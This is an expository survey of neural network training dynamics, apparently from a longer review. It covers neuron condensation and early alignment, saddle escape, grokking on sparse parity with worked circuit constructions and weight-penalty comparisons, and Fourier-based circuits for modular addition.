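In a diagonal network each coefficient has its own neuron, but in a wide ReLU network many neurons can turn towards the same direction and grow together, so it is more accurate to say that it learns one direction at a time. Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) call this grouping condensation in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*. In their simplest example, a network with one input and 100 ReLU neurons learned a sum of four ReLU functions from evenly spaced points between −1 and 1. The initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.0001. The neurons gathered in a few directions early in training, and the number of directions rose as the fit improved. Some neurons never moved because they output zero on all the data and so had no gradient.

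In a network with one input variable, neurons that share a direction also share a kink. A condensed network can therefore have many active neurons but few distinct kinks, as can a minimal-norm network.

Whether this happens depends on the size of the initial weights. If they are large, a very wide network can fit the data while each weight barely moves, so its neurons keep roughly their random initial directions. Xu and colleagues summarise a theorem that locates the boundary between small and large initial weights for two-layer ReLU networks as the number of neurons m goes to infinity. If both layers start at the same scale and the output has no extra scaling factor, the boundary is a standard deviation of about 1/√m. Well below it, the distance the input weights move, relative to their initial size, goes to infinity, and well above it, that relative distance goes to zero. The theorem covers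 only how far the weights move, but experiments have found that they also condense when they move far.

Common default initial weights are much larger than those in the experiments. The standard schemes in the software library PyTorch use a standard deviation of roughly one over the square root of the layer's width. For a width of 100, this is 0.1, a thousand times the value in the example above. Some condensation still appears in larger networks. In a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, Xu's group found clear groups of similar filters in the last convolutional layer but not in the first. They examined only the finished network, so we can't tell whether the groups formed one after another.

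A theorem about the start of training covers a wider range of data. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, studied the function

G(w) = average over the data of (target × ReLU(w·x))

for directions w of length 1, with the bias included as an extra input that always equals 1. For squared error, G is the initial utility of a neuron with output weight 1. They proved that, while all neurons are still small, almost every neuron with a positive output weight turns towards a local maximum of G, and almost every neuron with a negative one towards a local minimum. The exceptions are neurons that switch off on all the data and those that start almost exactly opposite to the direction in which they are pulled.

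There are few such directions. For a given set of data points on which a neuron is active, G is linear and has at most one. Most examples in which researchers have analysed training from start to finish have only one or two in total, and an XOR task has four.

The theorem holds for ReLU and for leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. The initial weights must be below a threshold that depends on the data but not on the number of neurons, and each neuron's output weight must be at least as large as the length of its input weight vector. G must also have no saddle points, which is always true when each data point has two coordinates, such as one input plus the constant for the bias. A separate version of the theorem allows saddle points but places stricter conditions on the neurons.

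### When too few directions are left

Early alignment makes a network simpler before it has fitted any data, and can make it too simple to fit the data later. Boursier and Flammarion prove this for sets of three data points that two neurons can fit. One dataset that meets their conditions is (−0.9, 1), (0, 0.1) and (0.9, 1), which form a rough V. The neurons ReLU(1.056x + 0.05) and ReLU(−1.056x + 0.05) sum to a function that passes through all three points.

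For these data, G has a single maximum, at w = 0 with a positive bias. Neurons with positive output weights therefore turn into constants, except for those that are off at all three points and never move. The constants grow together until the output is 0.7, the average of the targets. The residual is then 0.3 at both ends and −0.6 in the middle. A neuron with a positive output weight that responded only at the right-hand end would have positive utility and could improve the fit, but no such neuron is left. The constants have zero utility because the residuals add up to zero. Neurons with negative output weights cannot help either, because growing one in any direction would leave the loss unchanged or raise it.

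The network therefore stays at 0.7 forever. For any dataset that meets the conditions, the network ends on the least-squares line, which a single neuron can represent. Adding neurons does not help, even infinitely many, because the threshold for the initial weights does not depend on the width. This result is consistent with earlier proofs that very wide networks reach zero loss, since those proofs assume either a smooth activation function or infinitely many data points.

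The failure also depends on each output weight starting at least as large as the neuron's input weights, which prevents it from ever changing sign. Without this restriction, some output weights change sign during alignment, and enough directions survive for the network to fit the three points. Leaky ReLU also avoids the failure here if the network is wide enough for the given initial scale, because neurons that ReLU would switch off can still move. But in a larger experiment without the restriction, the network still ended up equivalent to five neurons on data that needed eight.

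The risk of a poor fit is a drawback of starting with tiny weights to get a sparse circuit. Boursier and Flammarion suggest that an intermediate scale may be the best compromise, although it is harder to analyse than either extreme. They also suspect that some of these poor fits generalise well, because in both examples the network they found looked like the best possible fit with its few remaining neurons. If so, a network that doesn't fit every training point may still have learned the right function.

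### Building a network neuron by neuron

The alignment theorem covers only the first plateau. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) studies later plateaus in networks of any depth, near saddle points where some neurons have zero incoming and outgoing weights and the rest are at a local minimum of the loss. If training starts close enough to such a point, the small weights stay small for a long time while they either settle into a direction correlated with the residual or shrink further. This repeats the turning phase, with the residual in place of the target.

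The proof covers activation functions that are pure powers, such as x², and versions of ReLU raised to the fourth power or higher, but not ordinary ReLU. It also requires the loss to be steep enough around the local minimum. The proof does not cover what happens after the network leaves the saddle point. In experiments, training then approached another saddle point, where some neurons were still at zero.

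The number of neurons that start to grow depends on the activation function. In earlier experiments, Kumar and Haupt found that when they squared the activation or raised it to a higher power, typically only one neuron per layer kept nonzero weights early in training. With ReLU, several neurons in each layer did, but one per layer could have produced the same output.

Their algorithm, Neuron Pursuit, deliberately adds neurons one at a time. It starts with one neuron in each hidden layer and trains that network with gradient descent from specially chosen weights. It then adds a neuron, choosing its layer and its incoming and outgoing weights, trains the enlarged network, and repeats. Because the algorithm chooses each new neuron's weights afresh, it doesn't need a dormant neuron to still point in a useful direction, the condition that failed in the three-point example. The algorithm can show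 that networks can learn by adding neurons one at a time, but it is weak evidence that ordinary training works this way, because the algorithm doesn't let neurons appear in any other way.

### Deeper networks

Depth mainly changes how long the first plateau lasts. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, analysed networks with a single output and a smooth activation such as tanh. The first r layers start with small weights of scale ε and the others with weights of ordinary size. They proved that the time to leave the first plateau depends on r, and that the total number of layers affects only constant factors:

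| Layers that start small | Escape time, up to constant factors | With ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/Γ | 1/Γ |
| 2 | ln(1/ε)/Γ | 6.9/Γ |
| 3 | 1/(ε·Γ) | 1,000/Γ |
| 4 | 1/(ε²·Γ) | 1,000,000/Γ |

Γ is the length of the average of y·x over the data, and it measures how strongly the target correlates with the inputs. With three or more small layers, halving ε at least doubles the wait. A network can therefore lack a feature simply because training stopped before the plateau ended.

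Their second result shows that networks don't always learn strictly one feature at a time. They considered a target that is a sum of several nonlinear features, each depending on a different direction in the input. While all weights are tiny, a smooth activation function is almost linear, so the average of y·x determines the first direction the network learns. This direction mixes the features in proportions fixed by the target and the inputs, so the network starts to learn all of them at once, and the direction may not match any single feature. The result covers only the first escape, and features could still separate later.

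Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) offer a broader explanation of staged learning. Rawal and DeWeese describe the explanation as covering linear, ReLU, convolutional and attention networks. It says that training moves between invariant manifolds, which are sets of weight settings that gradient flow never leaves once it enters them. One example is the set of all two-layer networks in which a particular neuron has only zero weights. The gradient for those weights is zero, so the network behaves like a smaller one until something pushes it off the set.

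### Other optimisers

One coefficient outgrows the others because each weight moves in proportion to its gradient. An optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient moves every weight by the same amount, so this no longer happens. In the earlier example with inputs 2 and 1 and target 2, all four weights would grow together until both coefficients reached 2/3. With the same data, loss and initial weights as before, the result would have two nonzero coefficients instead of one.

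Adam's first step is almost exactly a sign step, though its later steps also depend on past gradients. Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, rescales each update to be about equally strong in every direction present in the gradient. If we write the example's weights as diagonal matrices and leave out momentum, Muon takes the same steps as the sign rule and also ends with both coefficients at 2/3. This suggests that such optimisers weaken the preference for sparse solutions, but we cannot tell from a two-coefficient example how much they weaken it in a real network.

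Sager and colleagues' modified rule left more neurons in use by equalising their gradients, which gives the general point some experimental support. In contrast, Xu and colleagues report that dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, encourages condensation.

### Why start with many neurons

Even though so few directions survive, one benefit of starting with many neurons is that a larger random set is more likely to contain one with noticeable utility. This matters most when the target has no correlation with any single input, as with the parity of several random bits. For that target, Γ is zero and Rawal and DeWeese's escape times do not apply.

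*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) compares the network width needed to compute the parity of k hidden bits among D with the width needed to discover it. Someone who knows which bits matter can build a network whose size depends on k but not on D. A learner has to find those bits from gradients, which in the paper's model contain errors of up to τ. If every gradient is smaller than τ, the learner may receive only zeros and never change its input weights.

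They measured a network's effective width by how many independent functions are needed to approximate its neurons' outputs, since a thousand near-copies are no more useful than one neuron. Ignoring logarithmic factors, constants that depend on k and differences in the signs of the weights, the effective width needed at the start is

D^(k−1) · τ²

For three hidden bits and a fixed error, doubling the number of inputs quadruples this width. If the error comes from averaging over N fresh examples, τ² is about 1/N, so using ten times as many examples allows a tenth of the width. The proof applies to learners that receive these noisy gradients and cannot change their input weights when every reading is zero. Gradient descent on a fixed training set can behave differently, for instance by fitting the examples through the output weights before it finds the hidden bits.

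## How a network computes the parity of three hidden bits with six or eight neurons

A few neurons are enough to compute the parity of three bits, but a network first has to find out which bits matter. In the sparse parity task, every input is a list of n coordinates, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. If k = 3 and the hidden coordinates happen to be the first three,

y = x₁·x₂·x₃

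The label is −1 when an odd number of the hidden coordinates are −1. The other coordinates are random and don't affect the label. "Sparse" here means that only a few of the inputs matter.

The task is hard because someone who knows only two of the three hidden bits still predicts the label no better than chance, since the third bit reverses it half the time. With 40 coordinates there are 9,880 possible triples, and thirty examples would usually rule out all the wrong ones. If the labels contain no errors, linear algebra finds the right triple quickly. Gradient descent works from averages over examples, which provide much less information. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains that a learner that sees only averages with a fixed level of noise needs on the order of n^k of them to find k hidden bits among n coordinates.

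### A small subnetwork takes over

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, trained two-layer ReLU networks with 1,000 neurons on the parity of 3 bits out of 40. They trained each network on 1,000 examples, with a weight decay of 0.01 and the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), which is zero once the output f(x) has the right sign and a size of at least 1. They ran the experiment five times with new training examples and initial weights, and tested each network on the same 100 inputs. Test accuracy stayed near chance for a long time before jumping to 100%, a pattern called grokking.

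To find out how many neurons a network was using, the group removed neurons in order of the size of their input weights, smallest first. They kept the smallest network that still made all the same predictions as the full one. This active subnetwork shrank by orders of magnitude when test accuracy jumped, and ended with 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons in the five runs.

Merrill's group traced those few neurons back through training. Until shortly before the jump, their weights were on average about as large as those of the other neurons and of a random set of the same size. Their weights then grew rapidly while the rest decayed. During this growth, the few neurons became able to reproduce the full network's predictions on their own, and the remaining neurons became worse at it. The neurons that had dominated while the network was fitting its training set grew slightly at first and then died out.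 The group found similar patterns with a tenth of the weight decay and with four hidden bits.

Merrill and colleagues describe this as a competition between a dense subnetwork that generalises poorly and a sparse one that generalises well. The timing fits that description, but they chose the sparse subnetwork after training by selecting the neurons that ended up large. Those neurons must have outgrown the others at some point, so the informative finding is that this happened just as accuracy rose. Merrill and colleagues think the growth probably caused the jump in accuracy, but they did not test this by, for example, holding those neurons' weights fixed.

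### Eight neurons, four neurons and six neurons

The final sizes led the group to suggest how the small subnetwork computes parity. Three bits have 2³ = 8 possible patterns, and a network can assign one neuron to each. For a pattern s = (s₁, s₂, s₃), that neuron is

ReLU(s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + s₃x₃ − 2)

The weighted sum is 3 if the input matches the pattern and at most 1 if it doesn't, so the neuron outputs 1 for its own pattern and 0 for the other seven. The neuron's output weight is the parity of its pattern. On the input (1, −1, 1), only the neuron for (1, −1, 1) is active, and its output weight is −1, so the network outputs −1. On (−1, −1, 1), a different neuron is active, with output weight +1, so the network outputs +1.

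Four neurons are also enough, because the sum X = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ determines the parity. A reviewer of the paper suggested this network:

f = 1 + 2·ReLU(X − 1) − ReLU(X + 1) − ReLU(−X − 1)

The constant 1 comes from a neuron with zero input weights and a bias of 1. One input for each possible value of X is enough to check the formula:

| Hidden bits | X | Constant | 2·ReLU(X − 1) | −ReLU(X + 1) | −ReLU(−X − 1) | Output |
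|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | −4 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| (1, −1, −1) | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, −1, −1) | −3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |

The six-neuron network in the paper combines broad and narrow neurons. When x₃ = 1, a broad neuron is active if at least one of the other two bits is −1, and it lowers the output slightly. Two narrow neurons each respond to only one of the patterns with positive parity, (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1), and raise the output by 10. On (−1, −1, 1), the broad neuron contributes −3 and a narrow one +10, so the output is 7. On (1, −1, 1), only the broad neuron is active and the output is −1. Three more neurons compute the parity when x₃ = −1.

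Because every run ended with six or eight neurons, Merrill and colleagues speculate that the trained networks use one of the two constructions with those sizes. A neuron count is much weaker evidence than reading the algorithm from the weights. Their pruning stops at the first neuron whose removal changes a prediction, so the count can include larger neurons that the network doesn't need. It can also include two neurons with the same direction, which are counted separately. The count also depends on the pruning method. In networks of width 2,048 trained on modular addition, Sager and colleagues found that removing the smallest neurons first left 143 neurons on average, while a greedy search left between 33 and 98.

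We could settle the question by checking the input weights. The eight-neuron network uses all eight sign patterns of the three relevant weights, while in the four-neuron network every neuron that receives the inputs has the same three signs or all three reversed. Merrill and colleagues compared neuron counts, not weights, so we know more about when the small subnetwork appears than about how it computes parity.

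### Would weight decay prefer eight neurons to four?

Merrill and colleagues say that their networks did not seem to find the four-neuron solution. Weight decay is an obvious possible explanation, since it could penalize that solution more than the ones they did find. They did not calculate the penalties, so the arithmetic that follows is not theirs.

As with points on a line, a neuron with output weight a, input weights w and bias b has a norm penalty of |a|·√(‖w‖² + b²) once optimally rescaled. For a fair comparison, each network must produce an output with the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1 for all eight patterns. Each neuron in the eight-neuron network then has a penalty of √(1 + 1 + 1 + 4) = √7, for a total of about 21.2. The neurons in the four-neuron network have penalties of 1, 4, 2 and 2, for a total of 9. On these figures, weight decay should strongly favour four neurons.

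But the eight neurons have a needlessly high threshold. The neuron ReLU((s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + s₃x₃ − 1)/2) gives exactly the same outputs on all eight patterns. Its three input weights and its bias all have size ½, so it costs only 1, and eight of them cost 8. The four-neuron network can also be made slightly cheaper:

f = ½·ReLU(1 − X) + 1.5·ReLU(X − 1) − ½·ReLU(X + 1) − 1.5·ReLU(−X − 1)

These neurons have weight penalties of 1, 3, 1 and 3, so the total is again 8. A six-neuron network has the same total penalty. It keeps 1.5·ReLU(X − 1) and −½·ReLU(X + 1), adds −½·ReLU(−X − 1), and uses three of the pattern neurons with the smaller penalty for the inputs with exactly two −1s.

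| Network | Cost as first written | Cost of the cheapest version |
|---|---|---|
| Eight neurons | 21.2 | 8 |
| Six neurons | 132.9 | 8 |
| Four neurons | 9 | 8 |

Any two-layer ReLU network of this kind has a total weight penalty of at least 8. Multiplying a neuron's contribution to the output by the correct label, then adding up the results over the eight patterns, gives a sum that can't exceed the neuron's penalty. The two are equal only if the three input weights and the bias all have the same size. If the network's output has the correct sign and a size of at least 1 on every pattern, the sums for all its neurons add up to at least 8, so the penalties must too.

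All three sizes therefore tie, and a weight penalty gives no reason to prefer eight neurons to four or four to eight. Nor are very small solutions out of reach for gradient descent. Barak and colleagues trained networks with only k neurons, which they describe as the minimum width for a parity of k bits. These networks also learned the task, although they needed batches of at least 16 examples. For three bits, an output constant makes this possible:

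f = ReLU(X + 3) − 2·ReLU(X + 1) + 2·ReLU(X − 1) − 1

Merrill's networks have no such constant, but the example shows how few neurons the function itself requires.

Symmetry may explain why the larger solutions appear when a network starts with 1,000 neurons. Reversing the signs of two hidden bits leaves the parity unchanged, and reversing one only reverses the label. No sign pattern therefore has an advantage on average, and a random layer starts with about 125 neurons for each. To reach the four-neuron solution, training would have to remove the neurons with six of the eight sign patterns, even though keeping them need not increase the penalty. Checking this conjecture would again require looking at the signs of the trained weights.

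### Progress before accuracy improves

Barak and colleagues argue that the network improves throughout the long wait before the jump, though it seems to be searching at random until it succeeds. Their reason is that even the first gradient contains a faint trace of the hidden bits.

A small example shows where the trace comes from. There are seven inputs, each 1 or −1, and the first three are the hidden bits. The neuron ReLU(x₁ + … + x₇ − 4) has output weight 1 and is active only when at most one input is −1, which happens for 8 of the 128 possible input combinations. If training rewards agreement between the output and the label y, the push on input weight i is the average of y·xᵢ over all 128 combinations, with those that leave the neuron inactive counted as zero.

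For i = 1, the product y·x₁ equals x₂·x₃, because x₁ squared is 1. Of the eight active inputs, six give +1 and two give −1, so the push is 4/128. For i = 4, the product is x₁·x₂·x₃·x₄. Four active inputs give +1 and four give −1, so the push is zero. Gradient descent therefore increases the three relevant weights and does not change the other four. The pushes differ only because the neuron is off on most inputs; for a linear neuron, both would be zero.

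In practice, a network has to estimate this difference from noisy gradients. In the case that Barak's group analysed, the difference is inversely proportional to n^((k−1)/2), so with three hidden bits, doubling the number of inputs halves it. The network then needs about four times as many examples, because the noise in an average falls with the square root of their number. Singh and colleagues proved that a single neuron with a smooth activation function can identify any sparse parity from one gradient if the measurement error is less than half the difference. With a gradient this precise, the network doesn't need the large width that their other results require.

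Several experiments count against random search. A random search is most likely to succeed on its first try, but in a million training runs, Barak and colleagues saw no very early successes. When they repeated training from the same initial weights with different examples, the time to success changed little, so it depended mainly on those weights. Extra neurons should also speed up a random search in proportion to their number, but on the task with 3 bits out of 40, the benefit levelled off in wide networks.

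The group also tracked the largest change in any single weight since the start of training. This number rose steadily while accuracy stayed flat, and it behaved differently when they trained on random labels. They proved that accuracy can stay flat while weights grow steadily in a simplified network that multiplies k weighted sums together. For example, when three relevant weights have each grown from 0.1 to 0.5, their product is still only 0.125. With three or more hidden bits and many inputs, such a network spends almost all its training time with an error of at least 49%.

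The proof for ordinary two-layer ReLU networks is narrower. It requires an even k, an odd n, specially chosen initial weights and very large batches, so it doesn't cover the networks that Merrill and colleagues trained. Barak's group also used new examples at every step in its main experiments, so those networks had no fixed training set to fit first. But the group reliably saw grokking when it used small training sets and weight decay.

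*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent evidence, from networks that do grok. Its tasks included the parity of 3 bits out of 40. The researchers separated the last layer, which turns internal activity into an answer, from the earlier layers. They measured the smallest number of random dimensions to which they could reduce the internal activity and still reliably separate the answers with a flat boundary. A smaller number means that the earlier layers have organised the inputs better.

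Across the tasks and architectures tested, between 5% and 50% of the total improvement on test inputs came before test accuracy began to rise. Before then, the last layer's updates mostly favoured the training examples. These results are hard to reconcile with a strict version of an older account, in which the earlier layers hardly change until grokking starts. They also fit Merrill's finding that the important neurons grow late, since a neuron's weights can turn towards the relevant inputs before their overall size changes much.

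### Why the sparse circuit might win

Hidden progress explains how a network can find the right bits, but not why it abandons a solution that already fits its training examples. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that weight decay causes the switch. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large outputs for the correct answers with small weights.

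In this account, a network quickly learns a memorising circuit, then more slowly develops a generalising circuit that gives more output for the same total weight. Once both exist, gradient descent can lower the penalised loss by strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one. A memorising circuit has to store each new example, so the total weight it needs should grow with the training set, while a generalising circuit can handle new examples unchanged. Above some critical dataset size, the generalising circuit should therefore be more efficient.

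Varma's group tested this on small transformers, the type of network used in language models, that added numbers modulo 113:

- They trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised. To reach a given output, these networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew. Networks that relied almost entirely on the generalising method did not.
- They trained networks on all the data until they generalised, then continued on a small part of it. Below a certain dataset size, test accuracy collapsed, which they call ungrokking. The threshold barely changed with the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts.
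- They trained 200 networks near the estimated critical size. At least six ended with middling test accuracy, as they would if the two circuits were about equally efficient.

The ungrokking experiment is the most convincing of these, because few other explanations would lead us to expect a network to lose a perfect solution just by training on fewer examples. Repeating it on nine other arithmetic and permutation tasks gave similar results on most of them, but not on parity.

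The account fits parity well in some respects. The three constructions cost 8 however many training examples there are, and the 37 irrelevant inputs add nothing to that cost. Under the hinge loss, the training loss can reach zero, after which only weight decay changes the weights. Merrill and colleagues attribute the loss of neurons to this. A full test would also need the cost of memorising the same 1,000 examples, which neither group calculated. Even if efficiency explains why the parity circuit replaces memorisation, it can't explain why that circuit has six or eight neurons, because the lowest-cost four-neuron circuit is just as efficient.

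The theory also does not fully explain grokking without weight decay, which Gning and Dohmatob later proved possible in a linear model. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest that gradient descent itself may also favour efficient circuits, adding to the effect of weight decay. They also concede that a single critical dataset size is too simple. One network trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples, while networks that had already generalised kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. The outcome therefore depends on where training starts as well as on which circuit is more efficient.

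Sager and colleagues give another reason to separate grokking from sparsity. In their setup, networks learned sparse parity without any delay, and equalising the neurons' gradients still spread the computation over more neurons. They attribute idle neurons in modular addition to gradients too weak to offset weight decay, and this explanation also held for plain gradient descent, which Merrill's group used. The count of six or eight neurons may therefore depend as much on the training rule as on parity.

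### When networks miss parity

Three hidden bits are an easy case. Barak and colleagues found that training time grew roughly as a power of n on small problems, but that the power increased on larger ones. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) summarises a 2025 proof by Shoshani and Shamir that gradient training of two-layer ReLU networks fails on parities, with the guarantee of failure strengthening exponentially as k grows.

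The difficulty can arise even without bad local minima. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies a network that combines its inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on up a tree. Such a network can compute the parity of all n bits, and it has no bad minimum-norm local minima. But at one point where the network has half-learned the task, every downhill path is almost flat. The loss along any such path falls no faster than the distance moved raised to the power n/2. With 32 bits, moving a distance of 0.1 would lower the loss by at most a constant times 10⁻¹⁶, which ordinary training could hardly detect.

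The architecture and the amount of data also affect whether a network succeeds. Paren trained fully connected networks and transformers on parities in which about half the bits were relevant, which is much harder than 3 out of 40. The fully connected networks kept improving with more data. The transformers performed better with incorrect labels but worse on long parities, and with a fixed number of training steps, extra data could make them worse. In one comparison, Paren doubled the width setting and the number of steps and raised the number of examples from 8,000 to 240,000, and the larger transformer did worse.

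With the larger datasets, the transformers learned too slowly to finish in time. They were not overfitting, because accuracy on the training examples also stayed low. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, so that each network saw every example about 320 times, the problem shrank but did not disappear.

These results appear to conflict with a 2025 theorem by Han and Ghoshdastidar, which Paren also cites. They proved that a single attention head, the part of a transformer that selects which inputs to read, can efficiently find the relevant bits where a fully connected network with as many parameters cannot. Paren's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the fully connected networks, a lower learning rate, and weight decay and dropout, which the fully connected networks lacked.

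## How a trained network adds numbers modulo a prime

For modular addition, unlike parity, researchers have found a formula for the trained weights and can derive the network's answers from it.

The task is to add two whole numbers x and y, each between 0 and p − 1, and give the remainder after division by p. A clock does this with p = 12, since four hours after 10 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Most experiments use a prime p, such as 23, 59 or 113. The network receives each number as one of p unrelated symbols, so the input doesn't indicate that 3 comes between 2 and 4. The network scores every possible answer and outputs the one with the highest score.

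Addition modulo a prime p is easy on a circle. If each number x sits at the angle 2πx/p, adding two numbers means adding their angles, and a full turn leads back to the start, just as a sum of p goes back to 0. The numbers can also go around the circle k times, with x at the angle 2πkx/p, where k is the frequency. For p = 23 there are 11 different frequencies, because k and 23 − k give the same circle in opposite directions.

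A cosine turns a position on the circle into a score for each answer j:

cos(ω(x + y − j)), with ω = 2πk/p

The correct answer scores 1 and every other answer scores less. With one frequency, the gap is small. For p = 23, for example, the two closest wrong answers score 0.963. But each frequency has a different pair of closest wrong answers, so adding the scores from several frequencies widens the gap.

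### Reading the frequencies and phases

The 512-neuron network that He and colleagues trained to add modulo 23 has no biases. Each neuron uses the same input weights θ for both numbers and has one output weight ξ for each answer:

score of j = sum over all neurons of ξ[j]·ReLU(θ[x] + θ[y])

The group trained this network on all 529 pairs of inputs because the weights are then easier to interpret. Its perfect accuracy is therefore no evidence that it generalises. The reading goes as follows:

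1. Apply a discrete Fourier transform to a neuron's 23 input weights. They are close to a single wave, α·cos(ωj + φ), with height α and phase (horizontal shift) φ.
2. Do the same with the neuron's 23 output weights. They are close to β·cos(ωj + ψ), with the same frequency.
3. Compare the two phases. The output phase ψ is twice the input phase φ, up to full turns.
4. Sort the neurons by frequency and compare the phases within each group. They cover the circle almost evenly, and the heights are similar for all neurons.

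Four numbers (a frequency, two heights and a phase) thus replace a neuron's 46 weights. Each neuron is therefore sparse in frequencies, although the network is not sparse in neurons. Earlier work had found the single frequencies and the doubled phases. He et al. also measured how evenly the phases are spread, which the rest of the calculation depends on.

### What one neuron contributes

ReLU makes the algebra awkward, so He and colleagues derived the result for neurons that square their input instead. The input to one neuron is

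α·cos(ωx + φ) + α·cos(ωy + φ) = 2α·cos(ω(x − y)/2)·cos(ω(x + y)/2 + φ)

The last factor contains the sum x + y, but at half the angle. Squaring doubles the angle, because cos²(t) = ½ + ½·cos(2t). Multiplying by the output weight β·cos(ωj + 2φ) then gives the neuron's contribution to the score of answer j:

α²β·cos²(ω(x − y)/2)·[cos(ω(x + y − j)) + 2·cos(ωj + 2φ) + cos(ω(x + y + j) + 4φ)]

The first term in the square brackets is the score we want. It does not contain φ, because the 2φ in the output weight cancels the 2φ that squaring produces. Any output phase other than 2φ would move the peak away from x + y.

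The other two terms depend on φ and can favour wrong answers, so a single neuron is unreliable. These terms cancel when we add neurons with the same frequency and evenly spread phases. Three neurons of equal size with phases of 0°, 120° and 240° are enough, because doubling or quadrupling these phases still gives three evenly spaced angles, whose cosines add up to zero.

By this count, a squaring network could add modulo 23 with three neurons for each of the 11 frequencies, or 33 in total. The trained network has an average of about 47 neurons per frequency. According to He and colleagues, training can succeed with a much narrower layer, but a wide one makes the pattern easier to see.

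### From one frequency to a correct answer

After the cancellation, each frequency contributes

cos²(ω(x − y)/2)·cos(ω(x + y − j))

up to a factor that is the same for all frequencies. The squared cosine is a weakness. It is close to zero when the two inputs are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, and that frequency then contributes almost nothing.

Suppose p = 5 and the inputs are 1 and 3. Frequency 1 places them 144° apart, and frequency 2 places them 72° apart, so frequency 2 has much more influence on the result. Up to a common factor, the scores are:

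| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.06 | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Frequency 2 | −1.06 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −1.06 | 1.31 |
| Total | −1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1 | 1.5 |

The correct answer, 4, has the highest total. He et al. proved a general formula for the total. It gives every answer −1, then adds p/2 to the answer x + y and p/4 to each of the answers 2x and 2y, with all answers taken modulo p. In the example, 2x is 2 and 2y is 6, which equals 1 modulo 5, so the wrong answers 2 and 1 have false peaks.

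The false peaks come from the squared cosine, which contains the wave cos(ω(x − y)). Multiplying this wave by cos(ω(x + y − j)) produces two new waves that peak at j = 2x and j = 2y. The correct answer's score is always at least p/4 higher than the scores at these peaks. Larger weights multiply all the scores and widen this gap, so the probability that the network gives the correct answer can come arbitrarily close to 1.

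The group also built networks of 128 neurons by hand to test how much the variety of frequencies and phases matters. With all 11 frequencies and evenly spread phases, the loss was about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. It rose to 0.029 with four frequencies and 1.64 with one. With all 11 frequencies but phases confined to a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, worse than the 3.14 from giving every answer the same probability. All of these networks had neurons of the same size, so the comparison shows which arrangement uses them most efficiently. A network with few frequencies can still work well if its weights are larger.

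### Replacing ReLU after training

The derivation assumes that neurons square their input, but the trained neurons use ReLU. To test whether this matters, He and colleagues replaced ReLU in the finished network with other functions, without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% when the replacement was the absolute value, the second, fourth or eighth power, or the exponential function. Accuracy fell to 4.1% when the neurons passed on their input unchanged and to 3.6% when they cubed their input, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

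We can explain this by splitting each activation function into an even part, which is the same at z and −z, and an odd part, which changes sign. For ReLU, these are ½|z| and ½z. When the phases cover the circle evenly, a typical neuron has a counterpart with the same frequency and a phase half a turn away. The counterpart's input has the opposite sign, but its output weights are the same because their phase is twice the input phase, so half a turn becomes a full turn. The odd parts of the two neurons therefore cancel and the even parts add up. The activation functions z and z³ have no even part, so nothing useful is left.

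This activation-swap test is good evidence that the squaring formula describes the main calculation in the ReLU network, though some details differ. ReLU gives |cos(ω(x − y)/2)| where squaring gives cos²(ω(x − y)/2). Measured from the baseline, the same derivation gives false peaks a third as high as the true peak with ReLU, compared with half as high with squaring. The test also applies only to a finished network. When He and colleagues trained with squaring from the start, a few neurons often grew much faster than the others and training became unstable.

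### The first readings

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) had earlier found a similar method in a one-layer transformer. They trained it to add modulo 113 on 30% of the possible pairs. The network first turns each number into an embedding, a list of 128 trainable values. An attention layer combines the embeddings, and 512 ReLU neurons process the result.

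Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeable in the embeddings, and the later layers relied on five of them. This network is therefore sparse in frequencies as a whole, while He's network uses every frequency. Nanda's group concluded that it adds angles with the identity

cos(ω(x + y)) = cos(ωx)·cos(ωy) − sin(ωx)·sin(ωy)

and a similar one for the sine, and then scores each answer with cos(ω(x + y − j)).

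Interventions on the network supported this account. In 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's output. Replacing those neurons' outputs with the formulas raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores greatly raised the loss, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%.

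The interventions leave little doubt that the network depends on these five frequencies, but it was less clear how the neurons multiply cosines. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) object that Nanda's group described the ReLU layer's inputs and outputs, but not how the layer turns one into the other.

Nanda's group also used their reading to follow the network through training. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the intact network's loss on the training examples stayed flat, but the loss with the five frequencies removed rose steadily, so the network was coming to depend on them. The test loss fell only afterwards, so the circuit formed before the network generalised. These measurements do not explain why training produced a circuit with those five frequencies.

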